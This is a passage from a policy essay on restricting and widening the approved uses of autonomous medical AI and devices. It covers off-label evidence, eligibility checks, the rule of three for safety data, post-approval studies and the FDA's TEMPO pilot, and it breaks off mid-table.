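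Win and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Outcomes and Stent Thrombosis Following Off-label Use of Drug-Eluting Stents*, followed 3,323 American patients, of whom 54.7% had received a stent off-label. Within a year, 17.5% of the off-label group had died, had a heart attack or needed a repeat procedure, compared with 8.9% of the others. The risk was still about twice as high after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

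These figures can't show that off-label use caused the harm. A patient with a long narrowing in a branching artery is likely to do worse than one with a short, simple narrowing whatever the doctor does, and statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences. A fairer test compares difficult cases treated with the new stent to equally difficult cases treated with the old one.

*A Comparison of Bare-Metal and Drug-Eluting Stents for Off-Label Indications* (Marroquin et al., 2008) used a registry of 6,551 patients. Use was off-label in 48.7% of patients with drug-eluting stents and 54.7% of those with bare-metal stents. Among these off-label patients, the adjusted risk of death or heart attack over a year did not differ significantly between the two kinds of stent, and those with drug-eluting stents needed fewer repeat procedures. Most of the excess harm in the earlier comparison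 therefore probably came from the patients' disease. But the study was observational, followed patients for only a year, and did not compare stents with bypass surgery, which might have been better for some of these patients.

Off-label use was much rarer with the transcatheter heart valve. In *Trends and Outcomes of Off-label Use of Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, Hira and colleagues (2017) examined 23,847 patients in the American national registry and found that 9.5% had received the device off-label, for example because their aortic valve had two flaps instead of three. The rate ranged from zero to 34.7% across hospitals. In the first year, 25.6% of the off-label patients died, compared with 22.1% of the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for their other illnesses. The off-label patients' risk of death in the first 30 days remained 27%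 higher after adjustment, possibly in part because the device was used in anatomy it was not designed for.

Medicare's payment rules may help explain why doctors stayed closer to the label with valves than with stents. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid for approved uses only if the hospital entered the patient in a national registry, and for other uses only within a clinical study. Most patients who need an aortic valve are old enough for Medicare. An insurer can refuse to pay for a use that the FDA has no power to forbid, and outsiders can use a registry to count how often such use occurs.

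Automated insulin pumps are a closer parallel to autonomous AI. They read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust the insulin without anyone's approval. Doctors have used them in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, a group most pumps' labels did not cover. Two trials randomly assigned such women to a pump or to their usual insulin treatment, which made it unlikely that one group was sicker at the start.

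In the CRISTAL trial, Benhalima and colleagues (2024) tested Medtronic's MiniMed 780G in 95 pregnant women in Belgium and the Netherlands. Women using the pump spent 66.5% of the time in the target glucose range for pregnancy, compared with 63.2% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the pump users spent less time with dangerously low glucose. In the CIRCUIT trial, Donovan and colleagues (2025) tested Tandem's Control-IQ in 91 pregnant women in Canada and Australia and found a much larger difference in time in range, 65.4% compared with 50.3%. The two trials used different comparison groups as well as different pumps, so their results don't establish that one pump is better. They show that off-label use of this kind can help, and that a good result with one product can't be assumed for another.

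The software can also be unsuitable for patients it was not built for. The lowest glucose target a user can set on the 780G is 100 milligrams per decilitre, but doctors usually want a pregnant woman's fasting glucose below 95. *Expert Guidance on Off-Label Use of Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy in Pregnancies Complicated by Diabetes* (Szmuilowicz et al., 2023) describes a workaround in which the patient reports carbohydrates she has not eaten so that the pump gives more insulin. An experienced diabetes team can supervise this safely, but otherwise a machine that adjusts doses by itself would be acting on false information without expert supervision.

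### The case for going beyond the label

Labels often lag behind medical knowledge. A company has to pay for the study that would extend the label, and it may have no commercial reason to do so for a rare disease or for children. If doctors had to follow the label, they would have to deny those patients a treatment that probably works. Cannavale and colleagues note that interventional radiologists, who treat patients through small tubes guided by imaging, invented and adapted many of their own devices. In 2007, the specialty's American society said that it strongly supported off-label use based on "sound scientific evidence and/or sound medical opinion", and that insurers should pay for it when it was safe and effective.

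France has tried a middle course for drugs. Under a 2012 decree, the authorities can issue a temporary recommendation for an off-label use, so that patients get the treatment early while the authorities monitor its benefits and risks.

The argument for off-label use relies on a clinician's judgement about an individual patient. The Virginia Mason doctors picked their Class III patients individually and then stayed in the room. An autonomous system can remove both safeguards. A doctor who enrols all her patients over 75 in a prescription-renewal program makes one decision about hundreds of people, and may not check on any of them again for months.

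A sensible compromise would be to let clinicians use the software outside its low-risk group, but only for advice. For example, the program could prepare a prescription renewal for a patient with kidney disease, but a doctor would have to approve it before it went to the pharmacy. The patient would get some of the benefit, and the maker could learn something from the doctor's corrections about how well the software handles such cases.

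### When the approved group is hard to find

A limit on use works only if the people who must observe it can tell where it lies. The limits on European radiology products are often unclear. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) examined intended-use statements that they had collected in 2022 from the makers of 139 AI products certified for sale in Europe. They checked each statement for six items: the medical condition, part of the body, patient population, user, setting and way of working.

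Only seven statements contained all six items, and 78 contained three or fewer. The items that matter most for a low-risk approval were missing most often. The statements specified a patient population for 29 products (21%) and a setting for 24 (17%). They specified a population for two of the 18 products for sorting urgent cases. Products certified under the EU's newer and stricter regulation had a specified population somewhat more often (10 of 32), but none of the nine in the higher of its two risk classes had a specified setting.

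Thirteen products also had disclaimers that conflicted with their claims. One chest X-ray program listed suspected abnormalities and marked where they were, yet its maker stated that it was not meant to diagnose patients or help plan their care. A disclaimer like this may protect the company in court, but it leaves radiologists unsure what the program is for.

The picture may be somewhat better or worse than these numbers suggest, because the makers of another 46 products did not reply, and a hospital that buys a product may get fuller instructions than the statement its maker supplied for the study. Still, Britain's device regulator has also called vague intended purposes a "common issue". If a statement doesn't specify which patients a product is for, using a program designed for adults on children's scans is not clearly off-label, and a restriction to low-risk patients would have no basis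 in the statement.

Advertising can make the limits even less clear. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the public marketing of 119 software-heavy devices with the FDA's summaries of their clearance. Companies advertised 15 of the devices (12.6%) as having AI or something similar, although the summaries did not mention it and the FDA did not list the devices as AI-enabled. Marketing for another eight used suggestive words such as "smart".

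Clark and colleagues looked for mentions of AI and did not check whether companies were promoting their devices for unapproved patients, so the 12.6% figure doesn't mean that an eighth of these companies promoted off-label use. A short clearance summary might also omit a feature that the FDA had examined. The figure does show that buyers can't rely on advertising to learn what the agency reviewed.

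More direct evidence comes from a letter the FDA sent to healthcare providers in April 2022 about software that looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain, a cause of severe strokes. The FDA had cleared these programs to alert specialists to urgent scans, which a specialist would then read in the usual way. It warned that providers might be relying on the programs for diagnosis, and that this could harm patients. Even if the patients are exactly the ones on the label, such reliance changes the software's role from moving a scan up the queue to influencing whether anyone thinks the patient is having a stroke. If busy staff stop checking the scans it does not flag, an advisory program can become autonomous in practice without any change to its code.

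### Software that refuses ineligible patients

Unlike a stent, software can check eligibility at every use and stop if the patient doesn't qualify. Doctronic's check of pharmacy records and Nolla's screening for age and pregnancy both work this way. Tandem built a simpler check into the original Control-IQ, whose label limited use to people aged six and over. The pump's automatic mode would run only if the user entered a body weight of at least 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and a daily insulin total of at least 10 units.

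The Tandem check also shows the method's main weakness, which is that users can enter false information. A parent who wanted the automatic mode for a 40-pound child could type in 55. This would get past the check and also make the pump more dangerous, because the software would limit its doses as if the child were heavier.

How well a program can refuse patients outside the approved group depends first on where it gets its facts. It can confirm a drug's name from pharmacy records, and an outside identity check can establish a patient's age. For pregnancy or a recent hospital stay, it usually has to rely on the patient's answer. The least reliable facts are sometimes the most important, so when an answer or record is missing, the program should refuse or refer the patient and never assume that the patient qualifies.

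Patients can also learn which answers get them accepted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to a renewal service and 100 are ineligible. The screening questions catch 90 of the 100, so the other 10 make up 1.1% of the 910 people accepted. If half of the 90 try again with different answers and succeed, there are 55 ineligible patients among 955, or 5.8%, about five times the earlier share with the same questions. A service can prevent much of this by keeping the first set of answers and sending anyone who changes them to a clinician.

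Someone also has to control the age limit setting. If a hospital can switch it off in a menu, the limit is only a warning. A regulator could require the maker to lock the setting and to apply for a wider indication before changing it. It could also require a record of every refusal and override, which would show how many ineligible people tried to use the product. The maker has a reason to resist these requirements because it loses a sale each time the product refuses a patient.

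A locked limit would also have excluded the Class III patients whom the Virginia Mason doctors chose with care. That seems acceptable for a machine that acts alone, but it is harder to defend if a doctor will check the result. In that case, the lock could stop the software from acting but still let it give advice.

Driverless taxis show that use can be kept within approved limits, but the comparison with medicine is imperfect. Waymo, the largest American operator, lets its cars drive only within mapped areas of certain cities, and its app rejects destinations outside them. Each car always tracks its location, so a passenger can't persuade it to leave the area. A patient's risk can't be determined as reliably. Conditions can also change during a journey, even in a well-mapped area. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, a number of Waymo cars stopped at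 junctions inside the approved area and blocked traffic, and the company suspended the service. A medical system likewise needs a way to detect when an eligible patient has become a dangerous case, and a person ready to take over.

### Chatbots with no approved group

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have no medical indication, and so no approved group of patients, but many people use them for health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users did so each week. A KFF poll published in March, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that 32% of US adults had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year, the same share that had used social media for it.

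Most of those people wanted quick advice, KFF found, but trouble affording or getting care also played a part, especially among younger adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some people use chatbots to diagnose themselves or learn more about laboratory results, and that nearly all users found the information helpful. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found some of the biggest increases in use among adults aged 45 and over, who are more likely to have the long-term illnesses that a cautious regulator would exclude from a first approval.

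The FDA has so far left these products alone. In January 2026, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said of tools that simply provide information, "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. That month, the FDA issued new guidance on advisory software and wellness products. Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* described it as relaxing restrictions on low-risk products, but *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, concluded that many existing policies remained and that the guidance was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

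The legal exemption for advisory software covers only software that advises health professionals, so it doesn't explain the FDA's restraint toward chatbots that advise patients. These chatbots stay outside FDA review partly because their makers say they are not for diagnosis or treatment. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a commentary by two students published by Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, challenges this reasoning. It discusses ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which can draw on a user's medical records. The commentary argues that the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from what customers do with it, and that the disclaimer should not count for much if OpenAI knows people will ask for diagnoses and does little to prevent it.

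The case against a product that invites people to upload their medical records is reasonable. It is weaker against general chatbots, since people also diagnose themselves with search engines, which the FDA has never treated as medical devices. The rule that protects a company from being judged on its knowledge of off-label use would not help OpenAI, because it applies only to devices the FDA has already approved or cleared.

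In August 2026, the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* asked for views on a possible new approach to devices that use generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to its web page, the paper proposes no change in policy. The paper sketches a scale with two dimensions, which Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. One is the harm that a wrong output could do. The other is how much the software does by itself, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. These devices may accept open-ended inputs and give different outputs for similar ones (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), which could make it harder to hold them to a narrow indication.

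The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which of these products count as medical devices, as Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The firm expects that formal policy could take months or years, noting that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later. By November, the agency had received hundreds of comments and was still planning its policy, Reuter reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

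A company that accepts a narrow indication has to compete with products that have none. For example, an approved app might assess rashes only in healthy adults. If it turns away a man whose immune system is weak from cancer treatment, he may send the same photograph to a chatbot. The refusal protects him from the app's mistakes but not the chatbot's, and mistakes matter most for patients like him. How much a restriction protects people therefore depends on what they do after being refused. The app would help him more if it connected him to a doctor immediately instead of only turning him away.

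An approved medical app and an unapproved chatbot might run on the same AI model. According to Covington, the FDA's paper would have the device's manufacturer evaluate the finished product, not the general-purpose model underneath it. A company could spend years proving that its app was safe for healthy adults while the model's developer offered a chatbot that answered the same questions from anyone, with no trial. Sandalow and colleagues report that some makers avoid explicit medical claims or present their products as wellness tools to stay outside FDA review, and that others have dropped promising tools because authorisation is costly and complex. Consumers may not realise which products the agency has examined.

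An approved product that has permission to act keeps one advantage over free chatbots. A chatbot can explain what tretinoin does, but it can't send a prescription to a Utah pharmacy, as Nolla's system can. Free chatbots therefore threaten restricted products that only give information more than those that renew a drug or issue an official report. The advantage of being able to act could shrink as chatbots gain the ability to carry out tasks for their users. The FDA's paper discusses such *agentic* systems, but Covington notes that the paper proposes no separate framework for them and acknowledges that some may not be subject to device regulation.

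## Collecting evidence while the restriction holds

If a restriction holds, the regulator can learn from a well-defined group of patients. After a year without a serious accident in that group, the company will probably want the restriction lifted. The strength of its case depends largely on how many patients the machine treated, and a few hundred safe cases are much weaker evidence than most people expect.

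### How many safe cases it takes

Suppose each use of a machine has the same probability *p* of causing serious harm, regardless of what happens in other uses. The probability that *n* uses cause no serious harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A machine that seriously harms 1 patient in 100 therefore has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of causing no serious harm in its first 100 patients.

A clean record can't prove that the rate is zero, but it can make high rates implausible. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate solves this equation:

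(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A simpler version comes from rearranging this as (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, if none of *n* patients comes to harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. The rule has been in the medical literature since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it to estimate an upper limit on the risk of side effects that no trial patient had.

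| Cases with no serious harm | Highest rate still plausible | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 in 4 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 in 17 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1 in 334 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

In Utah, doctors review 250 prescriptions in each drug group before the AI can renew those drugs without advance review. Even if they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. A system that made a serious error in 1 renewal out of 200 would have a 29% chance of making none in 250. Over the next 100,000 renewals, it would make about 500.

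The error rate is less certain for individual drugs. If only ten of the 250 prescriptions were for rivaroxaban and none contained an error, the true error rate for that drug could still plausibly be as high as 26%. The table uses the exact formula because the shortcut 3/*n* is unreliable for samples this small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut only for samples of more than 30.

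A few bad results raise the limit moderately. The 95% upper limit is about 4.7/*n* with one event and 6.3/*n* with two. Legion Health's agreement with Utah requires the AI and clinicians to agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements. A system with four disagreements could have a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%.

The same arithmetic applies to Virginia Mason's first year with Sedasys. None of its 2,677 colonoscopies involved a rescue by an anaesthesia professional, which excludes rescue rates above about 1 in 900. That was a good result, but even at the usual 95% confidence it doesn't quite exclude rates above the FDA's limit of 1 in 1,000.

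### When a clean record means less than it seems

The rule of three holds only if researchers would have noticed any harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how long they followed the patients. If the researchers would have caught only half of the serious events, 3,000 cases with no recorded events count as about 1,500, and rule out only rates above 1 in 500. A doctor who checks a renewal on the day it is issued may notice a wrong dose, but can't know whether the patient will bleed three weeks later.

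Some harm also happens whatever the machine does. A post-approval study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller, planned to enrol 1,250 patients in emergency care. According to *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, if none had developed liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not received it. Utah would face the same difficulty if it counted hospital admissions among people on blood-pressure tablets, since some would be admitted even if their own doctor had renewed the prescription.

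Finally, the cases have to come from the same version of the software. If a company updates its software twice during a study of 3,000 patients, the regulator may have 1,000 cases of each version, and 1,000 cases without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1 in 334. Restarting the count after every small correction would be excessive, but the retuning that Doctronic has discussed would probably justify it.

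### What the larger Sedasys study would have shown

The FDA allowed at most one rescue among the 7,430 patients in the larger Sedasys study. By the binomial formula, a machine with a true rescue rate of 1 in 1,000 would have had only a 0.5% chance of passing.

It offered much less protection against the opposite mistake, keeping the restriction on a machine that met the FDA's requirement. If the true rate had been 1 in 5,000, five times better than the FDA required, the study would have had about 1.5 rescues on average. The chance of two or more, which would have kept the restriction in place, would have been about 44%. Even at a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that chance would have been about 17%.

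These figures are minimums, because the study would also have failed if poor training had caused the first rescue. If poor training had caused every rescue, the study would have had a 77% chance of failing at a true rate of 1 in 5,000 and a 52% chance at 1 in 10,000.

The next table shows the machine's chance of passing under the FDA's design and under two hypothetical alternatives, leaving the training rule aside.

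| True rescue rate | FDA's design: 7,430 patients, at most 1 rescue | 7,430 patients, at most 3 rescues | 12,600 patients, at most 4 rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 11% | 49% | 25% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 56% | 94% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83% | 99% | 99% |

Allowing three rescues would have made a safe machine much more likely to pass the study, but an unsafe one would have passed 6% of the time. To keep the original protection and still pass most machines with a rate of 1 in 5,000, the FDA would have needed about 70% more patients.

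Whether a false pass or a false failure is worse depends on the harm the restriction prevents and the benefit it withholds. The FDA had reason to be strict, because a patient who needed a rescue might have died in a clinic with no anaesthesia professional. But a false failure would have kept Sedasys out of such clinics, and their patients would have gone on receiving midazolam and an opioid. A regulator should work out both error rates before it sets a release criterion. Otherwise, a good product may have little chance of passing, and the company may see little point in paying for the test.

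The smaller Sedasys study was stricter still, since it did not allow a single failure to respond to an alarm. If staff respond properly to 99.5% of alarms and the study records 200, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. A rule like this requires staff to be perfect, and staff in a hospital that relied on anaesthesiologists would probably fail it too.

Neither study was impossibly large. At Virginia Mason's rate of use, three hospitals could have supplied 7,430 patients in about a year.

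### Why healthy patients provide so little evidence

Starting with low-risk patients increases the number of patients needed to study serious harm. If such harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 healthy patients and 1 in 100 frail ones, a regulator who wants to study ten cases needs about 100,000 healthy patients, but only 1,000 frail ones.

Comparing two methods takes even more patients. Suppose a machine doubles the risk of serious harm, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this in a randomised trial at the usual significance level. If the risk rises from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, they need about 2,300 patients in each group. If it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, they need about 235,000 in each group. No device maker will run a trial that large, so a low-risk approval will usually rest on evidence other than a direct comparison of serious harm.

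Instead of measuring a rare harm directly, trials usually measure a more common event that tends to come before it. The Sedasys trial, for example, measured drops in blood oxygen. A regulator can then learn from hundreds of patients, but only if the common event predicts the harm. A brief drop in oxygen does little damage to most healthy people, and a machine that prevented many brief drops could still mishandle a rare prolonged one.

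For prescriptions, a useful substitute would be the number of renewals that a reviewer stopped because they could have put the patient in hospital.

### Which results carry over to sicker patients

Even excellent evidence from healthy patients doesn't show that the machine is safe for other patients, although some findings do apply to them.

Evidence about software faults carries over best from low-risk to high-risk patients, because the same code runs for everyone. A program can misread the dose on a pill bottle, confuse two patients with the same name or lose its connection to the pharmacy network whether the patient is healthy or frail. A pump can also deliver the wrong volume to either. A long period of low-risk use is a good way to find such faults, since low-risk patients can usually tolerate them.

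Most of what staff learn about operating the machine also carries over to sicker patients. Nurses who have answered hundreds of Sedasys alarms know what each one means and how to lift a patient's chin. But sicker patients set off more alarms, and staff have less time to respond. A team that answers three alarms a day perfectly may do worse with thirty, and after months without a serious alarm it may have stopped expecting one.

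The rate of harm in low-risk patients does not predict the rate in higher-risk patients. A healthy person can stop breathing for half a minute with little effect, while someone with severe lung disease may be in danger much sooner, even though the machine may behave identically in both cases. Only 18 Class III patients received Sedasys in the main trial, and even if none had been harmed, a true harm rate of about 15% would still have been plausible.

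An AI system's clinical judgement may also fail to carry over to sicker patients, because they have different problems. Renewing a statin for a healthy 50-year-old involves few difficult decisions. For an 80-year-old who takes nine medicines and has failing kidneys, the system has to notice interactions that its earlier patients never had. It may have made thousands of correct renewals for healthier patients without ever having to do this.

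A machine that harms healthy patients will very probably harm frail ones too, so failure in healthy patients is strong evidence against widening the approval. Success in healthy patients is only weak evidence for widening it.

Before extending a device to high-risk patients, a company can gather better evidence about them without putting them at risk by running a silent trial, like the NHS trial of chest X-ray software. The method suits X-rays and prescription renewals, where the software makes one decision at a time. It works less well for a machine like Sedasys, because each dose changes the patient's next reading. A silent trial of Sedasys could show what the machine would have done first, but not how the patient would have responded.

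### What happens to the studies that regulators order

In 2015, the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined 313 post-approval studies that the FDA had ordered since 2007. Companies had completed 20% of them, while 72% were still running and 8% were inactive. The FDA judged that most of the running studies were making adequate progress. The completion rate was low partly because many studies were designed to follow patients for years.

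Rathi, Krumholz and colleagues (2015) looked at high-risk devices that the FDA approved in 2010 and 2011. Companies had reported completing 6 of the 33 studies that the agency required. Doctors were meanwhile using the devices, so for several years most patients received them without the evidence that the FDA had wanted.

The Sedasys studies were not finished either. An unfinished study normally has little consequence for a company, which can go on selling the device as before, but Ethicon could not get the on-site requirement removed without results. Making removal depend on results is safer for patients, because the restriction stays in place if the company loses interest. It also gives the company a reason to finish, although evidently not a strong enough one for Ethicon.

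### Why incident reports can't fill the gap

A regulator that waits for reports of harm instead of ordering studies may miss some cases. American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and hospitals have similar duties, but doctors in private offices and patients at home report only if they choose to.

*The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022) cites an FDA estimate that only 0.5% of device incidents are reported to the agency. If that rate applied to an AI system, 10,000 uses without a report would rule out only harm rates above about 6%. The true reporting rate surely varies, and a death in an operating theatre is more likely to be reported than a faulty reading, but a lack of reports is still very weak evidence of safety. Drug regulators recognise this problem and tell companies in their guidance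 not to use spontaneous reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

Reporting may be even worse for autonomous systems. Morrell and colleagues point out that the user is often the patient, who can't judge the product's performance as well as a doctor could. A woman whose retinal scan was wrongly cleared will not know it for months, and when her sight worsens she may blame her diabetes. Morrell and colleagues propose keeping physicians involved in monitoring all but the lowest-risk products, under a written agreement at each practice. This would improve reporting but take up some of the time the product was supposed to save.

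### Three outcome-tested devices among 1,357

Companies rarely produce strong evidence unless someone requires it. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials and published results for every AI device that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025.

| | Devices | Share of all 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
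| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested mainly on patient outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The researchers defined patient outcomes as results such as death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to carry out daily activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another substitute for these outcomes, and three measured effects on workflow. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and companies sponsored 32 of the 34. Anaesthesiology, the field a successor to Sedasys would belong to, had 22 authorised devices and no registered trials.

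The count probably misses some evidence. The researchers found trials mainly through registry numbers on the FDA's summary pages, so a trial that began after a device was cleared might not appear. It might also miss MASAI, a large trial of mammography software in Sweden. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see, and that a lack of published evidence doesn't prove poor oversight. Most of these devices advise a doctor, and a tool that measures the size of a heart chamber may not need a trial that counts deaths.

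Even if the true number were ten times higher, it would be about 2% of devices. The trials also tended to exclude the patients a regulator would later need to know about. Almost all excluded children, and 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women. Only nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup. A company that wanted to extend its approval from healthy adults to one of these groups would usually have to start without any evidence about that group.

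Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% were linked to recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. A regulator that checked each product closely for only its first year would therefore catch many faults early but miss about half of those that eventually led to a recall.

### Heart valves: no data, no payment

From 2012, Medicare collected data more effectively by tying payment for transcatheter heart valves to participation in the national registry. The American societies for heart surgeons and cardiologists ran the registry together. Hospitals had to record deaths, strokes and other complications, and follow each patient for at least a year.

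This produced data on more patients than any ordinary post-approval study could. Carroll and colleagues (2020) reported on 276,316 patients treated between 2011 and 2019, and found that the share who died within 30 days fell from 7.2% to 2.5%. Doctors had become more skilled and the valves had improved, but doctors were also treating healthier patients as the FDA widened the approval, so the fall can't be credited to better treatment alone.

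The original trials took place at expert centres, so researchers also used the registry to answer questions that those trials could not. Vemulapalli and colleagues (2019) used registry data to compare hospitals. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that 3.19% of patients died within 30 days at the hospitals that did the fewest procedures, against 2.66% at those that did the most. They needed more than 100,000 procedures to detect a gap that small.

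A registry has no randomly chosen comparison group, and hospitals supply their own data. It can show that patients with a certain condition do badly, but not always whether another treatment would have worked better. Medicare's method also requires an insurer with a payment to withhold. If patients pay for renewals themselves, as Doctronic's do, the state would have to make reporting data a condition of the permission.

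### DERM: three years to produce the evidence

The British program DERM, made by Skin Analytics, comes closer to the kind of autonomy that Utah is testing. It analyzes magnified photographs of moles and other skin marks from adults whose family doctors have urgently referred them for possible skin cancer. If it classifies a mark as harmless, the clinic can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the photograph.

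In May 2025, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, recommended DERM conditionally. NHS hospitals could use it for three years while they and the company collected more evidence, after which NICE would review its recommendation. Early results suggested that DERM could roughly halve the number of these patients dermatologists had to see. NICE asked for more research on a competing program, Moleanalyzer pro, instead of giving it the same permission.

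One gap in the evidence was how well DERM worked on black and brown skin. This gap may be hard to fill because, when the rule of three is applied to missed cancers, *n* is the number of cancers, not photographs. To exclude a miss rate above 5% for melanoma in people with dark skin, hospitals would need about 60 such melanomas, with none missed. Melanoma is rare in this group, so even a busy national programme might take years to find 60. NICE may have to decide in 2028 with strong evidence for most patients and weak evidence for some. It could then keep a dermatologist's review for patients for whom the evidence is too weak.

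Hospitals also have to find out what happened to the people DERM discharged. Otherwise, a missed melanoma will look like a correct result until the patient comes back.

### The FDA's TEMPO pilot

In December 2025, the FDA announced its own scheme offering early access in exchange for data. The *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025) invites companies to offer certain digital devices for uses the agency has not yet authorised. The pilot covers digital health devices in general, but two of its first four participants use generative AI, according to *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

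The pilot depends on *enforcement discretion*, where the FDA agrees not to enforce particular rules against a particular company. These can include the requirements for premarket authorisation, permission to test an unapproved device, informed consent and ethics review. The company may offer the device only within ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that began in July 2026 and pays for the care of long-term conditions according to results. The usual rules still apply elsewhere.

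The FDA limits the risk of its pilot in several ways. A device must not present a potential for serious risk to patients, and it must support outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. The conditions include high blood pressure, diabetes, long-term muscle or joint pain, depression and anxiety. The agency plans to choose up to about ten US-based companies in each of four clinical areas. Patients must give "enhanced consent" after learning that the device is in an FDA pilot and that the agency will receive some of their data, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA opens a CMS-linked side door*.

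In return, each company must collect data on how patients fare and share them with the FDA. The agency suggests that applicants propose performance goals, a statistical plan, and interim reports, for example every six months. It expects companies to use the pilot data to apply eventually for ordinary authorisation, and FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* says the agency will discuss a timetable with each one. Taking part does not guarantee that the FDA will authorise the device.

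On 22 July 2026, the FDA named Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, as the first participant in its TEMPO pilot. Dexcom's program combines glucose readings with AI-generated advice, and is meant to help detect prediabetes and type 2 diabetes and improve blood sugar in people with prediabetes. According to the FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the agency has not yet evaluated whether devices in the pilot are effective for these uses.

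Three more companies had joined by late August. Cadence makes software that helps doctors and nurses adjust blood-pressure medicines in adults with more severe hypertension. Limbic offers talking therapy by telephone with an AI voice, overseen by a clinician. SonderMind has an app for adults with anxiety or depression. MedTech Dive reported that SonderMind's app is not for people who are suicidal or have psychosis, mania or post-traumatic stress disorder, and Limbic also excludes several conditions.

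TEMPO avoids one of the problems that caused the Sedasys studies to fail, because companies collect the data while treating paying patients and will later need it to keep their devices on the market. It may also avoid part of the carry-over problem, because the evidence will come from patients whom device trials often leave out. Most people on Medicare are over 65, and many have several illnesses.

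But the FDA has not published a minimum number of patients, a required comparison group or a result that every device must reach. Companies propose their own goals, which are not yet public. Suppose Limbic's patients feel less depressed after three months. Many people with depression improve in that time anyway, so without a comparison group the FDA could not tell how much the AI had helped. Rare harms would also be hard to detect. If 1,000 people used the service and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 334 by the rule of three, which is high for a telephone service.

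Devices that use generative AI pose a further difficulty because the manufacturer may build them on a model that another company controls and updates. If that model changed halfway through a TEMPO study, the FDA would have to decide whether data from the earlier patients still counted. The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the finished device, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*. The discussion paper also suggests a possible "competency assessment", loosely based on doctors' training, in which a device would first take benchmark tests and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use.

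## Widening the approved use

A company with good results from low-risk patients may want to treat more people. Only the company can ask the FDA for a wider indication, and it may not do so if revenue from the new patients would not cover the cost of a study.

### What the company has to show

The evidence depends on how the product first reached the market.

| Original route | How the company asks | What it must show | Main grounds for refusal |
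|---|---|---|---|
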